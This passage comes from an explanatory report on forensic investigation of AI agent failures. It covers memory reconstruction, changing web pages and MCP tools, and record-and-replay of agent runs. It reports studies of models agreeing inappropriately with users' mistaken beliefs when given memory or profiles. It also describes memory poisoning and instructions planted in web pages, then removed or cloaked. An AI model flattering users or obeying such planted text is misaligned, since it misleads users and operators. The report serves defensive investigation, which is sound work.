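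Their own breakdown suggests that formatting also contributes to the sycophancy. On the moral dilemmas, replacing the notes with the full chat, but still presenting it to the model as memories, lowered sycophancy from 31.2% to 21.4%. Keeping the notes but presenting them as chat lowered it about as much, to 20.0%. On the science questions, changing the content made a bigger difference than changing the format.

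These tests ran in March 2026 on the vendors' hosted services with default settings. Bensal and colleagues had no control over those services, and they acknowledge that improvements may make the results outdated.

Neither study cleanly separates the effect of a user profile from that of the conversation around it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a factorial design that varies the two independently. The one-paragraph profile described the right user, described somebody else, or was absent. The earlier conversation, 32,000 tokens long, was personal, consisted of unrelated science, maths and coding questions, mixed the two, or was absent. The researchers, most of them at Meta, put 3,298 test messages to 14 models and counted inappropriate agreement, meaning validation of a claim that called for correction, qualification or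 resistance.

The right user's profile, placed directly before the question, raised the rate by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Personal conversation without a profile added between 1.70 and 2.55 points, even when it came from a different persona, while the unrelated technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45. When the technical conversation stood between the profile and the question, the profile itself added only 3.87 points. An investigator therefore needs to know where in the context the profile was.

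The personas were synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed assistants go wrong. It does give a sense of how little an average proves about a single case. Without personalisation, the models agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time, going by the averages for users who were more or less open to disagreement. With the profile, this becomes about 29%. If the profile never improved an answer, then

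$$\frac{22}{29} \approx 76\%$$

of the bad answers that came with a profile would have been bad without it. So even when the right profile was in the context, it often wasn't the reason for the failure.

### Memory as it stood at time *t*

Recovering an old state of memory is like working out an old bank balance. The investigator starts from a stored state $M_0$ and applies every logged write up to time $t$, in order:

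$$M_t = w_k(\dots w_2(w_1(M_0))\dots)$$

A write is any addition, merge, overwrite or deletion, whether the model, a background process or the user made it. The log has to contain the text that each write produced, because nobody can repeat a merge exactly from an entry that only records "merged two notes".

In the table, the user in the medicine case has two more notes, and the provider happened to store a copy of her memory on 1 May.

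| Date | Event | Notes in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | The assistant saves note A | A: "takes 5 mg of the medicine" |
| 1 May | The provider stores a copy | A |
| 20 May | The assistant saves note B | A; B: "wants short answers" |
| 9 June, 10:02 | The assistant gives the harmful answer | A; B |
| 9 June, 10:05 | The assistant saves note C | A; B; C: "worries about side effects" |
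| 14 July | The assistant overwrites note A | A: "takes 5 mg of the medicine once a week"; B; C |
| 3 August | The user deletes note B | A in its new wording; C |
| 15 September | An investigator opens the memory page | A in its new wording; C |

Only one write falls between the stored copy and the harmful answer, so the memory at 10:02 on 9 June consisted of A in its old wording and B. The September page is wrong about every note. It shows the corrected version of A and omits B, the note that might explain why the answer was brief and didn't advise her to check with a pharmacist. It also includes C, which did not exist yet, so the model looks as if it had ignored her worries. The log needs times as well as dates, because a system that saves notes during a conversation, as Claude does, can add a note minutes after the answer in question.

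Outside investigators will rarely have both a stored copy and a full log. Anthropic's audit log for enterprise customers records when an administrator switches memory on or off for the whole organisation, but not edits by individual members. ChatGPT has a version history for saved memories on some plans. Anthropic says Claude users can export their memory as a backup. An export from before the incident could serve as $M_0$.

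Changes to the product can also cut off access to old memories. Anthropic's older design condensed a user's chats into one summary and updated it every 24 hours, so the exact text behind an answer might have lasted only a day. In 2026, the company moved most users to the current topic-based design and offered an export of the old memory until 9 September.

### Why reprocessing the old chats does not bring the notes back

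Even if the old chats survive, running them through the memory system again may not reproduce the original notes. A model writes the notes, as it does compaction summaries, and may write different ones the second time. The result also depends on which notes were already in memory when each conversation ended, on any edits the user made, and perhaps on emails or files that are not in the chats.

The memory system has probably changed too. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own scores, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026. An improved system might well keep "once a week" when it reprocesses the March chat, and the investigator would then believe that the model had a correct note in June and failed to use it. The system that writes and retrieves the notes can make a large difference. After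 the same conversations, GPT-5.2 agreed with the user's mistaken belief more than twice as often with Mem0 as with Zep.

If the provider has kept the March version of its extraction step, reprocessing can still show how often that step leaves out the schedule. Running the March chat through it a hundred times would help distinguish a rare slip from a defect that probably affected other users.

Even a perfect copy of $M_t$ does not show which notes reached the model, because the search index and the ranking also change. If the system passes on only the five best matches, newer notes can push out an old one. If the provider replaces the embedding function, every score changes. Suppose the March note scored 0.52 against the June question, just above a threshold of 0.50. With a newer embedding function it might score 0.47, and a search in September would leave out the note that caused the harm.

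To repeat the June search, an investigator would need the index, embedding function and ranking settings from June, along with the exact text of the query. An investigator who has a saved copy of the June request doesn't need to repeat the search, because the request contains the notes that the harness inserted. They would still need the log of writes to find out where a note came from and what it replaced.

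### False notes and planted notes

Notes can be false even without an attack. Extraction can lose a detail, as with the weekly dose, or store a user's mistaken belief, as in the experiments by Bensal and colleagues. Notes can also become false over time, and OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become outdated.

An accurate note can still cause a failure. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) studies agents that store verdicts, such as a record that some piece of work passed a check. The record stays true, but the reasons for the verdict may later stop holding because of a change the agent doesn't see, and it then publishes something that would no longer pass. The proposed remedy is for the agent to record the reasons for each verdict and consult them before relying on it. In the main setting, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification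 calls, but it works only to the extent that the agent records its reasons.

An attacker can also plant a note, an attack that security researchers call memory poisoning. The agent reads outside material that contains a false claim, the memory system saves the claim, and an ordinary question can retrieve it weeks later. The conversation that fails then contains nothing suspicious except the note, and the material it came from may no longer exist. If the harness inserts all notes as one plain list, the planted note looks like something the user said, and an investigator could wrongly blame her for it.

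Notes stored as plain text don't show where they came from or how far to trust them. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) tries to solve this problem by storing notes as typed records. These records did better than existing memory systems on two tests of long-term memory, though writing them took extra computation. They would not stop a system from saving a false claim, but they could keep that claim from being mistaken for the user's own words.

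### Tracing an answer back to a stored note

Tracing a note depends on what the system recorded when writing it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agents, recommends storing the source type, the time, the agent that wrote the note, the supporting evidence, what was done to that evidence, a confidence level and the update history. Without a record of the source and how the system transformed it, investigators can later check only the note's text.

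*Agent Zero Memory* builds a shorter version of this into the store. Each item $x$ has a record

$$\pi(x) = \langle o(x),\, t(x),\, \mathrm{ev}(x) \rangle$$

where $o(x)$ is its origin, for example a dialogue, a document or the system's own inference, $t(x)$ is a creation time that nothing can later alter, and $\mathrm{ev}(x)$ is a pointer to the evidence. For the medicine note, the origin would be a dialogue, the time would be 12 March, and the pointer would lead to the message in which the user wrote "once a week". Anyone who compared the two would see at once what the note had left out, provided that the March chat still existed. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete the notes made from it, so a note can outlast its own evidence.

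The same system can produce "citation-locked" answers, which must cite a supporting item from memory for every claim. In the medicine case, such an answer would presumably cite the note for the 5 mg figure and the pharmacy page for the daily schedule, so the investigator would know which two items to examine.

A citation shows that a note supports a claim, but it doesn't show that the note caused the model to make the claim. In the experiments on sycophancy, the notes recorded the user's opinions, and a model that has drifted towards a user's opinion won't necessarily cite it. The responsible note is also hard to spot by reading. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from the question, the notes or both, whether memory would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The classifiers scored below 70% in most cases, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. To find out whether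 a particular note changed an answer, an investigator has to remove it from the context and run the model again.

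## Web pages, remote tools and other services that change

The developer of the medicine assistant and the company that runs it don't control the pharmacy's page, which the pharmacy edited in August without telling anyone. Agents depend on many outside services, including search engines, shops and tools that run on other companies' servers. An operator can copy its own files and databases, but its only record of an outside service is what the service returned, if the harness saved it.

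### What the agent received and what the service held

An observation $o_k$ from an outside service comes about in two steps. The service answers a request, and the harness turns the answer into something the model can take in:

$$o_k = g(f(u, t, c))$$

Here $u$ is the request, such as a web address, a search query or a tool call. The time is $t$, and $c$ is everything the service can detect about the client, including its location, login, cookies and software. The function $f$ is the service's response, which depends on its state at time $t$. The function $g$ is the harness's processing, which may remove formatting, cut off a long page or take a screenshot. Someone who opens the same address in a browser three months later changes $t$ and $c$ and skips $g$.

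An investigator may need both the observation and the state of the service behind it. The observation shows what the model had to work with, while the state of the service helps to show why it had that. The medicine case could have gone several ways:

| What the assistant received in June | What people saw on the pharmacy's site in June | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| The daily dosing table | The daily dosing table | The pharmacy's page, and the model's use of a table for another illness |
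| The daily dosing table | A correct page | An outdated copy in a cache, or different content for agents |
| An empty or blocked page | Either version | The fetching tool, and the model's decision to answer anyway |
| A correct page | A correct page | The stored note, or the model |

The same applies when an agent acts. Suppose a payment goes through, but the connection drops and the tool returns an error, so the agent pays again. The error explains the second payment, but only the bank's records show that the first one succeeded.

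### Successful downloads without the content

Web servers attach a status code to every response, and 200 means success. For *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) fetched 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a program that downloads pages without running their scripts. About 60% returned status 200, but 20.9% of those lacked the page's main content. Some were empty frames that a script would have filled in. Others were bot checks, block notices, or a homepage in place of the requested article.

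A language model assigned these labels and was somewhat too strict. On the part of the data that a second model reviewed, the share of apparent successes labeled as failures fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. A harness that logs only the address and the status code would record all of these failures as successes.

### Pages that disappear or change

Link rot, where an address stops working, is at least easy to notice. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of pages from 2013 were inaccessible ten years later. The figure for all pages from 2013 to 2023 was 25%. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) splits the 25% into 16% that were missing from sites that still worked and 9% whose whole domain was gone.

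Most investigations start sooner than that. From crawls of German university websites between 2013 and 2021, *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the turnover of addresses at about 27% a year. If the loss is steady, the share gone after three months is

$$1 - 0.73^{1/4} \approx 8\%$$

Social media posts can disappear much faster. Price (2024) reports in *New Report from Pew Research* that more than 40% of tweets in Turkish or Arabic were no longer visible within three months.

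Content drift, where the address still works but returns something else, is harder to notice than a dead link. Zhang rechecked sources that AI systems had cited in 2023 for claims that experts had checked. Of the sources that still loaded properly and had supported the claim in 2023, 5.8% no longer supported it. This is a fairly low rate for three years, but it excludes edits that did not affect the claim.

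When Zhang counted every response with status 200 as the real page, the apparent rate of drift rose to 21.9%. Of the 274 apparent changes, 217 were block pages, error pages, empty frames and the like. A model also judged whether each page supported its claim, so some of the increase may come from the model's errors. Still, an investigator who reopens a source and cannot find the text should rule out a failed download before concluding that the owner edited the page.

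### Different content for different visitors

Websites can often tell an agent from a person. In *FP-Agent*, Wang (2026) identified all seven browsing agents tested from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, though the network company Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) used network traffic as well as behaviour, and separated agents, crawlers and people with 100% accuracy on a test site. These experiments show that sites could treat agents differently from people, but they don't measure how many do.

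Some sites serve more than one version of a page to be helpful. Zhang found that 107 of the 10,000 most popular sites return Markdown, a plain text format, to any client that asks for it, so a person and an agent can receive different files from the same address.

Other sites block automated visitors. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) tried to read the home pages of 555 merchants with a simple downloader and an automated browser, both of which identified themselves as bots. Neither program could read the page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), including 15 of the 35 travel sites. Some sites accepted one program and refused the other. The researchers, who work for an AI company, did not test programs that hid what they were, so they cannot tell whether sites refused these programs because they identified themselves as bots.

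Of four merchants examined in more detail, three refused both programs but let in an ordinary browser that an AI assistant operated with a person present. An investigator's own browser may therefore show a complete page where the agent got a refusal.

The method used to fetch a page can affect what is retrieved, even when two programs claim to be the same browser. Zhang compared the simple program with an automated browser that ran each page's scripts, and gave both the same identification. The simple program failed to get the main content in 11.4% of cases where the browser got it. The reverse happened in 6.5%. In *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), agents encountered roughly one and a half times as many tracking organisations on a site's internal pages as a crawler did at the same addresses. That finding concerns advertising code, not the text that a model reads, but it shows that two automated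 visits to the same address can load different things.

### Search results, prices and stock

With search, the request itself can be lost, because AI search engines write their own queries. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked which pages ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity cited over 90 days. Each engine cited some pages of a website more than others, and the study measured how much of this pattern lasted. After two weeks, 47% of it remained for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 29%, 14% and zero. The engines generate new searches for every answer, and the search results also change over weeks. Typing the user's question into the same product in September is therefore weak evidence of which pages it found in June, so an investigator needs the queries and the list of results from June.

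Prices depend on where the client is. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked 330 online merchants for delivery to a New York address, but ran their programs from Ontario. The simple downloader received prices in Canadian dollars or pounds from 30 of the merchants. Pages also change with the dates requested. One hotel's site showed a notice of a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates the researchers wanted. If an agent had booked the room for those dates, an investigator who opened the page with its default dates would see a warning that the agent never received. Stock can also sell out within minutes, after which the page makes the agent's order look like a mistake.

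### Tools that change under the same name

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server sends the harness a list of its tools with a description of each, and the harness puts these descriptions into the context. The server's owner can change what an agent does by editing a description, without changing the tool itself.

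*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested remote MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. It also examined 515 servers with published version histories and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. Old versions often no longer run because the software they depend on has changed, so an investigator can't count on running the version from the day of the incident.

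The public MCP registry, a directory in which harnesses look up servers by name, doesn't solve this problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, or about 21% of all servers in the registry, had changed what they advertised. The remote address of 370 servers had moved to a different host while the server's name stayed the same. Many of these changes may be harmless, such as a clearer description or a cheaper hosting company. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so an investigator can't use it to find out what the model read, even with the exact name and version number. According to *MCP-38* (2026), current client software also doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes.

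*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports a slower rate of change, with only 3.3% of the registry's descriptions changing within 30 days. These descriptions are summaries of at most 100 characters, though, and a tool's own description can change while its summary stays the same.

### Instructions that someone planted and then removed

An attacker who hides instructions in a web page has good reason to remove them once an agent has read them. Afterwards the page looks harmless, and the agent seems to have acted for no reason.

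The attacker may not even need to remove them, because a site can show different content to different visitors. This is called cloaking, and *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a form of it aimed at AI agents. Cloaking is much older than these agents. *The Chameleon Attack* (2020) lists versions in which the content depends on the time of the visit, the browser's identification, a script redirect or the visitor's network address. If an investigator opens the page and finds it clean, even an hour after the incident, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent received a clean page. The text that the harness passed to the model is much stronger evidence of what the agent received.

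### What a sufficient capture holds

A capture should record what went into and came out of both steps in the formula above. That means:

- the returned bytes, with the status code and response headers
- the exact text or screenshot that the harness passed to the model
- the address requested and the address that finally responded, since a redirect can replace an article with a homepage
- the rest of the request, including search queries, tool arguments and headers such as the preferred language
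- the time
- the account, its permissions and the network location
- the version of the fetching tool and, for a remote tool, its full definition

The network location is easy to overlook. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues stored an excerpt and a hash with every observation, but added the location only after their pilot. Recorded times can also mislead because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the clocks in a distributed system may disagree. They also mention web agents whose logs record only a click on a region of a page. Without a screenshot, an investigator may not know whether the agent clicked "approve" or "cancel".

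Request headers often contain access tokens, which work like passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues list authentication tokens among the elements to record, but a safer log would identify the account and its permissions and leave out the token.

In a dispute, even a complete capture is only the operator's own account of events. At the four merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues examined closely, nothing else recorded the terms displayed before a purchase. They say a merchant's signature would show that it had committed to the terms, an independent witness could confirm that the site displayed them, and a payment processor's record would establish the amount and the time. None of this shows what reached the model, so an investigator would still need the harness's record.

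### What a hash can prove

A hash is a much smaller record than a full capture. SHA-256, a common hash function $H$, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Suppose the harness stored $h = H(x)$ for the June page $x$, and a copy $x'$ turns up later. If

$$H(x') = h$$

then the copy is, for all practical purposes, identical to the original, because nobody knows a way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

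A mismatch is less informative, since changing a single byte changes the hash. A page that displays the current time has a new hash every second. Bharti got 34 false mismatches out of 781 because one program removed spaces before hashing and another did not. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compares hashes to check whether AI search engines changed their citations because the cited pages had changed. It hashes only the human-readable text, which should avoid some of these false alarms.

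A hash cannot restore the content unless very little of it is missing. If the pharmacy overwrote its page and nobody kept a copy, the June hash could show that the September page is different, but not what the June page contained. But if an investigator has the whole June page except for a price below $1,000, a computer can try all 100,000 possible prices in seconds to find the one that reproduces the June hash.

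De Valois-Franklin and colleagues add that a hash does not prove when the capture took place. An outside timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time it arrived, which proves that the capture existed by then.

### Web archive files and public archives

Web archives usually store pages in WARC files, a standard format that a deployer could also use for its own agent. Each record has a date and, for a captured page, the address and the full response with its headers. The file can also include the request. A WARC file would cover $f$ in the formula above, but the harness would still have to save the text that $g$ produced.

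If nobody captured the page for the agent, a public archive may have a copy. The largest is the Wayback Machine, and Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports its coverage of the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's study. Of these addresses, 16% were dead but archived, and 10% were dead and lost. Another 18% were still online but not archived, so they would be lost if their owners took them down.

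These numbers overstate what an investigator can use, because they count a copy from any date. The Internet Archive also checked only status codes, not page contents, so error pages that returned status 200 could distort the count. Coverage of recent years looks especially high because Pew drew much of its sample from a collection that the Wayback Machine has also taken in. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* puts a crawl's coverage of German university websites at about 46%.

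The Internet Archive mentions gaps in its coverage of pages that rely heavily on scripts, sites that block bots, and pages behind login walls or paywalls. Its crawlers cannot open a user's mailbox or a patient's account, so the only other record of a private service may be the logs of the company that runs it.

In the medicine case, suppose an archive has copies of the pharmacy page from May and July. If both contain the daily dosing table, the June page probably did too. If the copies differ, the investigator can't tell which version the assistant received, unless the harness stored a hash of the page that matches one of them.

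### Reporting the whole trajectory

Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to decide before an incident what they will record. They argue that a single input and output are not enough to describe an agent's failure. Agents combine tools, data and other agents as they work, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing, and each component may have worked as intended. An incident report should therefore describe the trajectory, which is the sequence of steps that led to the harm, and state where all external data came from and how it reached the agent.

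The medicine case supports the main idea, since a report with only the June question and answer would leave out both the note and the page. Their rule that a version number is enough for sources the agent cannot alter is riskier. It works for a numbered release of a software library, because other people keep copies of that release. But most web pages have no version number, and Kraishan found that an MCP server's tool definitions can change while its version stays the same, so the log should include the data itself when the source is a live service.

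How much storage this takes depends on what the harness keeps. Suppose an agent reads 30 pages in each run, and a page takes up 2 MB with its images and scripts but only 20 KB as text. With 10,000 runs a day, this comes to

$$10{,}000 \times 30 \times 2\text{ MB} = 600\text{ GB} \quad\text{or}\quad 10{,}000 \times 30 \times 20\text{ KB} = 6\text{ GB}$$

a day. Most companies that run agents on this scale could afford to store the text. The full pages are a hundred times larger, though storing identical content only once would help. By recording only changes, Bharti reduced 51 MB of hashes to 1.3 MB. That data was unusually repetitive, since three quarters of the servers never changed, and pages that differ for every visitor would save much less. A harness could also hold the full pages until a run ends, then keep them only if the agent had made a payment, deleted something or taken another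 serious action. This would miss harmful advice, as in the medicine case, but the text would still be there.

Privacy is a more serious objection. An agent that sorts someone's email reads messages from people who never agreed to appear in its logs. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to limit the personal data they collect to what they need, and it's hard to know in advance what an investigation will need. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish between what a company logs and what it discloses. A public report might contain only broad categories, while a court could receive more detail. This protects the people in the emails from readers of the report, but not from anyone who breaks into the log. The experts also warn that an attacker might cause an incident to make the report reveal confidential information.

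Storing hashes in place of personal data offers little protection when the data is easy to guess. Anyone who has the hash of a phone number can find the number by hashing every possible number until one matches, just as an investigator could recover a missing price. Encrypting the captures would be better, especially if someone outside the company held the key and released only the records needed for an investigation.

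The proposal is based on expert opinion, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which elements should be mandatory and how much activity before and after an incident a log should cover. To test what a log needs to include, researchers would have to remove parts of the record from incidents with known causes and check whether investigators could still find the cause.

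## Recording a run and replaying it

Captured pages, notes and requests show what went into a run. To see what the harness did with them, an investigator can rerun it with the recorded answers in place of live ones. Programmers debugged ordinary software this way long before AI agents existed. The method works fairly well for agents too, though some of its limits matter more for them.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

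Bugs that appear only now and then are hard to study. A tool called rr, which began at Mozilla, records a failing run once and can then repeat it exactly. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain that this works because processors are mostly deterministic. A program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs nearly always does the same thing. The tool therefore records everything that enters the program from outside, plus the few things inside it that can vary, and the processor recomputes the rest.

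For rr, the boundary lies between the program and the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles files, the network and the clock. When the program asks the kernel to read a file, rr records the data the kernel returns. During replay, rr stops the program at the same request and writes the recorded data into the program's memory without opening the file.

Timing is harder to reproduce than data. Two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, may write to the same memory in either order, so rr runs only one thread at a time and records when it switches. This slows programs that do a lot in parallel. A job that compiled software on several processor cores took 7.85 times as long during recording, while four other test programs took less than twice as long. Another problem is memory that an unrecorded program can also write to. rr switches off the common kinds of sharing,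 and the user can often handle other cases by recording the second program too.

### The same method for an agent

An agent's harness is ordinary software, but its most important inputs come from a model, usually on another company's servers. The deployer can't record what happens inside the model, and the same request may produce a different response next time. A recorder for agents therefore treats the model much as rr treats the kernel, storing its inputs and outputs.

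*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool of the same name. The developer first marks every point where a rerun could go differently: each model call, each tool call, and each routing decision, where the harness chooses the next step. This takes one line of code per function. Whenever the run passes a marked point, Chronicle saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It removes secrets before storing anything. Each record gets a name and a number, so the third model call in a loop becomes `agent[3]`.

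To replay a run, the harness starts from the beginning. At each marked point, Chronicle finds the corresponding record and returns the stored output instead of making the call. The harness processes this output as it did the first time, which brings it to the next marked point.

Recorders differ in how they match a request to a record. Chronicle matches by name and count, so the harness's second order gets the second stored result. If the harness passes a point more or fewer times than in the original run, the replay stops. Chronicle doesn't detect when calls with different names swap places. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that looks up model answers by a hash of the entire request, including the system message, the user messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. If a single word differs, the lookup finds no record. But a hash of the content alone can't distinguish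 two identical requests, such as when an agent checks an order twice and gets "pending" and then "shipped".

Luan and colleagues check each request's position in the run and its content. If either doesn't match the recording, the replay stops and reports the divergence instead of searching ahead for a record that might fit. This seems the best rule for an investigation, because a more lenient system could return the stored answer to a different request, and the investigator would then be studying a run that never took place.

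The recorder also needs to store the raw responses from the model and tools, before other software changes them. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents that handled invented compliance alerts and data errors. When the software could not extract a decision from the model's answer, it filled in the last label on its list, and the logs don't show where it did so. It also rewrote the logs of cases in which the decision varied between runs, and left their lists of tool results empty. Those are the interesting runs, but a replay of them would have no tool results to give the agent.

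### Four conditions for an exact replay

Luan and colleagues state four conditions under which a replay reconstructs the recorded part of a run:

1. The task, the starting state, the program code and the configuration are the same as in the original.
2. The harness is deterministic, so the same state, input and answer always lead to the same next state.
3. The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the harness's state.
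4. The replay returns a recorded answer only after checking the position and content of the request, and it separately checks each reconstructed step against a hash of the original.

None of these conditions requires the model or the outside services to be deterministic, because the replay does not call them. To see why the conditions are enough, let $x_k$ be the internal state of the harness before its $k$-th call. The harness computes a request $q_k$ from that state, receives an answer $r_k$ (a model output or a tool result), and moves to its next state:

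$$q_k = Q(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = F(x_k, r_k)$$

The first condition makes the replay start from the original $x_1$. If the replay has reached the original $x_k$, it sends the original request, passes the check and receives the original $r_k$, so it also reaches the original $x_{k+1}$. By induction, every later state in the replay matches the original run.

The third condition is the easiest to break. Suppose the harness also reads the clock or draws a random number, and nobody recorded it. Then

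$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, r_k, z_k)$$

with an unrecorded input $z_k$ that may differ in the replay. The check on requests detects this only if the difference finds its way into a later request.

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how much one such input can matter. Liu and Lu re-ran the agents' code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, without making new model calls. With the declared settings, which included the random seed, 42 replays matched the archive in their printed outputs, database changes and test verdicts. When Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. They don't claim to know how the original harness handled the generator, but the declared settings evidently didn't fully describe the original setup.

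Of the 29 runs that did not match under the declared settings, 25 stopped because the text of a login credential had a different expiry time. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue despite the mismatch, 24 of the 25 ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original, so strict matching had rejected these replays over a difference that did not affect the outcome. Ignoring such differences is not safe in general, because a live model might react to the changed text, whereas the code here was fixed. In the remaining four runs, the outputs and verdicts matched but the database did not, so checking only outputs and verdicts can miss differences in the environment's final state.

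### Full replay, partial replay and live rerun

An investigator can choose which parts of a run to replay from the recording and which to execute live. This choice determines what the result can show, as the medicine case illustrates.

| Method | Model | Tools | Question in the medicine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | What did the harness do with the March note and the June page? |
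| Partial replay | Chosen calls live, the rest recorded | Chosen calls live, the rest recorded | Would a new check on dosing advice have stopped this answer? |
| Live rerun with frozen tools | New answers | Fixed as they were in June | How often does the model give this advice when it has the same information? |
| Live rerun with live tools | New answers | Live | What would the assistant tell her today? |

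Full replay is good for finding faults in the harness. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 was in the code that built the requests. If someone had recorded an affected session, including the encrypted reasoning, a replay with the same build should have rebuilt the defective requests without calling the model again. Replaying the recording with an older build should have stopped at the first request from which the bug had removed reasoning. But full replay cannot show why the model chose an action, because the model does not run.

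Partial replay tests a change to the software against a real past run. It keeps the events that led up to the failure, so the test doesn't depend on the model making the same mistake again. Luan and colleagues use a version that replays the record up to a chosen model call and runs live from that call onwards, so they can test a correction to the model's instructions.

Khatchadourian distinguishes a "live rerun", in which the agent calls its tools again, from a "controlled replay", in which the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a fixed rule for the tools' responses. If a live rerun turns out differently, the agent may have behaved differently or the tools may have returned something else. Freezing the tools rules out the second explanation. A controlled replay still has the model produce new answers, so it corresponds to the third row of the table, not the first.

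Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric* that research on testing agents often uses "replay" to mean giving recorded inputs to a live model. *NovaFabric* itself uses the word only for reconstructing a run from stored evidence. Because the meaning varies, anyone who reads that a company "replayed" an incident should ask which calls were live.

Investigators also have to decide what counts as the same result. Across three runs of each of Khatchadourian's 50 data-error cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order every time in only 26%. In one case, the model decided in every run to quarantine a record with a negative trade price, but it called the tool for escalating the problem to a person only in the first run. If the complaint was that nobody had told a human, comparing only the final decisions would miss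 this difference.

### What perfect fidelity means

A recorder can capture calls without developers marking each one. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, presents agrepl, which places a proxy between the agent and the network to record each request and response. During replay, the proxy looks up the recorded responses and blocks all outgoing traffic, so the agent can run without an internet connection. Mudasiru tested agrepl with 250 replays across five workloads and reports a replay fidelity of 1.0, the best possible score. The median time per step fell by 98.3% because the agent did not have to wait for real services.

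The project page of agrepl says that "Replay is a lookup, not a re-execution", although the agent's own program does run again. A perfect score therefore means that the proxy returned the recorded answers faithfully. It doesn't show that the model would produce them again, or that the recording was complete, since a network proxy doesn't record a local file or the computer's clock. *Proof of Execution* (2026) similarly defines the fidelity of its own replay method as consistency with the recorded context, and makes no claim about the outside world at the time of the replay. Its guarantee doesn't cover inputs that can vary and weren't captured.

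Chronicle's results need the same caution. Chawla and Koul tested it on six incidents, each consisting of a model call, a tool call and a second model call:

- a refund of the wrong size, because the agent had used the order number as the amount
- an invoice in the wrong currency
- a trade for far too many shares
- an email to too many people
- a payout to a substituted account
- the deletion of a production file

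They replayed all six in full 20 times, and every replay matched its recording. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per step, or 0.008% of a model call, assuming a call takes 300 milliseconds. When they timed calls to a small model on a laptop, the average call took 3,136 milliseconds with recording on and 3,045 with it off, a difference well within the normal variation between calls. A stored step took up at most 1.44 KB, though real agents with long contexts would presumably need far more. The overhead is therefore unlikely to be a good reason not to record the steps.

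In the six incidents, however, a small deterministic program stood in for each model and always gave the same answer. Twenty live runs should therefore have agreed with each other too. The 20 replays confirm that Chronicle returns what it has stored, but they don't test it on an agent whose model gives varying answers. Chawla and Koul say this, and add that their incidents lack the loops, retries and multiple agents that make real failures hard to reproduce.

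### A trade of 1,000 shares

The trade incident shows what partial replay can do. A request calls for a sale worth about $1,000, and the agent takes the dollar amount for a number of shares. The order tool sells 1,000 shares for about $190,000. At that price the correct order would have been about

$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{\$190} \approx 5.3 \text{ shares}$$

In response, the developers add a check to the order tool that blocks orders above a certain value, and they want to know whether it would have stopped this sale.

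A full replay can't show whether the new check would have blocked the sale. It returns the order tool's recorded result without running the check, so the sale goes through regardless of what the check contains. A live rerun isn't reliable either, because the model might read the amount correctly this time, and the check would then have no harmful order to block.

In Chronicle's partial replay, the first model call comes from the record, so the mistaken order for 1,000 shares reaches the tool as before. The order tool then runs live with its new code, and the second model call, which follows the tool's result, is also live. A test at the end verifies that the check blocked the order, and it fails with the old code and passes with the new. The live tool must not be connected to a real exchange, since testing the old code would then sell another 1,000 shares. Chawla and Koul advise using a sandbox,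 an isolated copy where actions have no outside effect.

As expected, in all six incidents the test failed the original code and passed both the corrected code and a version with harmless wording changes. The comparison method, which replayed every step from the record, failed all three versions in every incident because it reproduced the recorded unsafe result each time.

Chawla and Koul then tested whether the partial replays could detect damage to the new checks. They generated 192 mutants, which were copies of the corrected tools with one small change each, such as a different comparison sign or constant. The partial replays detected 51 of them, and the comparison method detected none.

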